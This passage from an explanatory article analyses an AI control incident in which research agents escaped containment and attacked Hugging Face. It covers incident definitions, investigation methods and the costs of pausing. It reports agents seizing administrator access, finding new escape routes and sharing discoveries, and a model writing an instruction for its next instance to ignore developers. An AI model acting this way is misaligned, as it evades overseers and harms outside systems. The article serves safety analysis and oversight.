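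Pauses delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and competitors may not pause. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. But according to The Free Press Journal, Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company does not believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to justify scaling at maximum speed.

### How OpenAI's plan combines the views

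OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack set out a plan in four parts.

| Part | Main changes | What it assumes | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger isolation with several independent barriers | People left ways out that engineers can close | Design error |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of reasoning and actions, with staff on call | Some agents will misbehave and people may miss it | Both |
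| Alignment | Changes to training, and tests throughout a model's life | The model's tendencies contributed to the attack | System property |
| Incident response | Clear rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run | Staff saw warnings but did not act on them correctly | Design error |

The parts are less separate than they appear in the table. OpenAI designed the containment assuming that agents may break through any one barrier, which is close to the system-property view. The alignment work includes correcting rewards that people chose badly, which fits the design-error view.

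The clearest improvement is in how staff should respond to an alert. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would probably have halted the run on 27 June, and it would help whether the agents' conduct came from a wrong setting or a tendency learned in training.

By November, OpenAI had also explained how the balance between alignment and isolation and monitoring should change over a model's life. During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it relies more on the other two. A deployed model needs wider access to be useful, so its alignment matters more. This division is sensible, but OpenAI needs good evidence of alignment by the time it relaxes the isolation.

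### What counts as a control incident

The agencies' definition of a control incident depends on who directed the agent. They call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. They count an action as instructed if an attacker hid the command in material the agent read (*prompt injection*) or built a hidden trigger into the model.

The GTG-1002 spying campaign was therefore not a control incident, because people directed it. The Medicare intrusion appears to be one, because nobody told the agent to get around the portal's restrictions. An incident can count even if no outsider is harmed. OpenAI's agents had probably done enough to qualify by the time they took administrator control of Artifactory in June.

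The agencies also define a *near-miss*, an event that does not become a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent's failed attempt to get online through Artifactory on 8 May seems to fit this definition. If OpenAI had treated the attempt as a warning, it would have had two months to act before the attack.

Control incidents differ from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, although the attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent might cause a control incident without any hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment from an account it was allowed to use.

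This definition distinguishes between an agent departing from its task on its own and an attacker misusing it. It does not settle whether the cause is a design error or a property of the system, because a human mistake can still lead to an uninstructed action. After classifying an event, investigators therefore still have to establish why the agent acted as it did.

The Mitiga executive who wrote about the guidance in TechRadar objects that it leaves out prompt injection and is not addressed to victims, though it does tell operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised. He is right that the distinction is of little use during an attack. Hugging Face could see an intruder in its systems but could not tell whether anyone had instructed it. The distinction is more useful afterwards. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that different causes may need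 different investigations even when the results look alike.

OpenAI has set itself a deadline of six business days to publish incidents it considers ready for disclosure, and twelve for those that need closer examination. Disclosure under these deadlines should be faster than it was for the Medicare intrusion. But OpenAI decides when a case is ready, and complicated cases, including those involving outside organisations, may take longer.

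### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. In a May 2026 report, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

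Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive people. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. To find the cause, they would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and then whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but investigators could publish basic facts sooner if they carried out a narrower one.

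The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only part of this, because its scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on one of the models involved to read the records, but the agencies' later guidance recommends that both people and models from a different family check key facts.

METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is the most direct available test of the two views. If OpenAI trained a copy of its research model without rewarding out-of-bounds probing, and the copy stayed within its limits, the rewards would look like the decisive mistake. If the copy still exceeded its limits, that would support the system-property view. Retraining a frontier model is expensive, so researchers might have to use a smaller one, whose behaviour would be weaker evidence.

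In some incidents, investigators find no obvious mistake to correct. Mediafax reports that an unreleased model in the Astra family put instructions unrelated to its task into 27 of its own summaries, including one telling the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and found no obvious gain in reward that would explain it. There may still be an ordinary explanation, but a developer would have to find it before knowing what to repair.

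### The cost of acting on the wrong view

If a developer blames a wrong setting when the agent's tendency is the larger problem, each repair works only until the agent finds another gap. The agencies recommend replaying an incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. If OpenAI had replayed the June break-in on its rebuilt system, the controls would probably have held, because OpenAI had blocked the route the agents used. But the agents got out by another route within two days. A better test would give fresh agents the original motive and let them look for a new route.

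The agencies warn that recovery after an incident in training should not reinforce the original behaviour or make later misconduct harder to detect. For example, a developer that simply penalised every visible escape attempt might teach the agent to hide its attempts.

The opposite error is to treat bad behaviour as an unavoidable property of capable systems. A company could use this view to excuse negligence, such as giving thousands of agents the same login. It might also put money into alignment research with uncertain results while neglecting basic security, which would also help human attackers. If a misconfiguration was the only problem, a long pause would deprive people of a useful system without making them much safer.

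An unnecessary pause mostly hurts the developer and its customers, whereas a tendency that the developer missed can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. This difference justifies some excess caution, especially for agents that can act on other people's systems. It does not justify an indefinite pause whenever the cause is uncertain, because that will often be the case.

Many measures are worth taking under either view, because reducing how often agents try to escape and reducing how often they succeed both lower the number of escapes. Suppose agents try to escape in 1% of runs and containment fails against 1% of attempts. Then 20,000 runs would lead to two escapes on average.

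| Change | Expected escapes in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Ten times fewer attempts | 0.2 |
| Containment that fails ten times less often | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.02 |

These invented figures assume that each attempt is independent, which was not true in July. The agents shared discoveries and used Artifactory both to communicate and to get out. Safety engineers call this kind of shared weakness a *common cause failure*. It is a good reason to use barriers that don't depend on the same program and to keep agents from sharing discoveries.

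Some measures are useful whatever the cause: limited permissions, live monitoring, records that agents can't alter, an easy way for agents to report that a task is impossible, and better security at the organisations they might attack. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for such measures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. To stay in control, people must notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and had the power to stop the run, but they made the wrong decision.

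The choice of view matters most for expensive measures such as long pauses and extensive retraining. A developer could first correct the known mistake, then let fresh agents try the same task in a well-contained setting. If the agents stop and report that they can't finish, and there is no sign that they recognised the test, the developer has some reason to resume. If they start looking for another way out, the developer has a much stronger reason to withhold the model and change its training.
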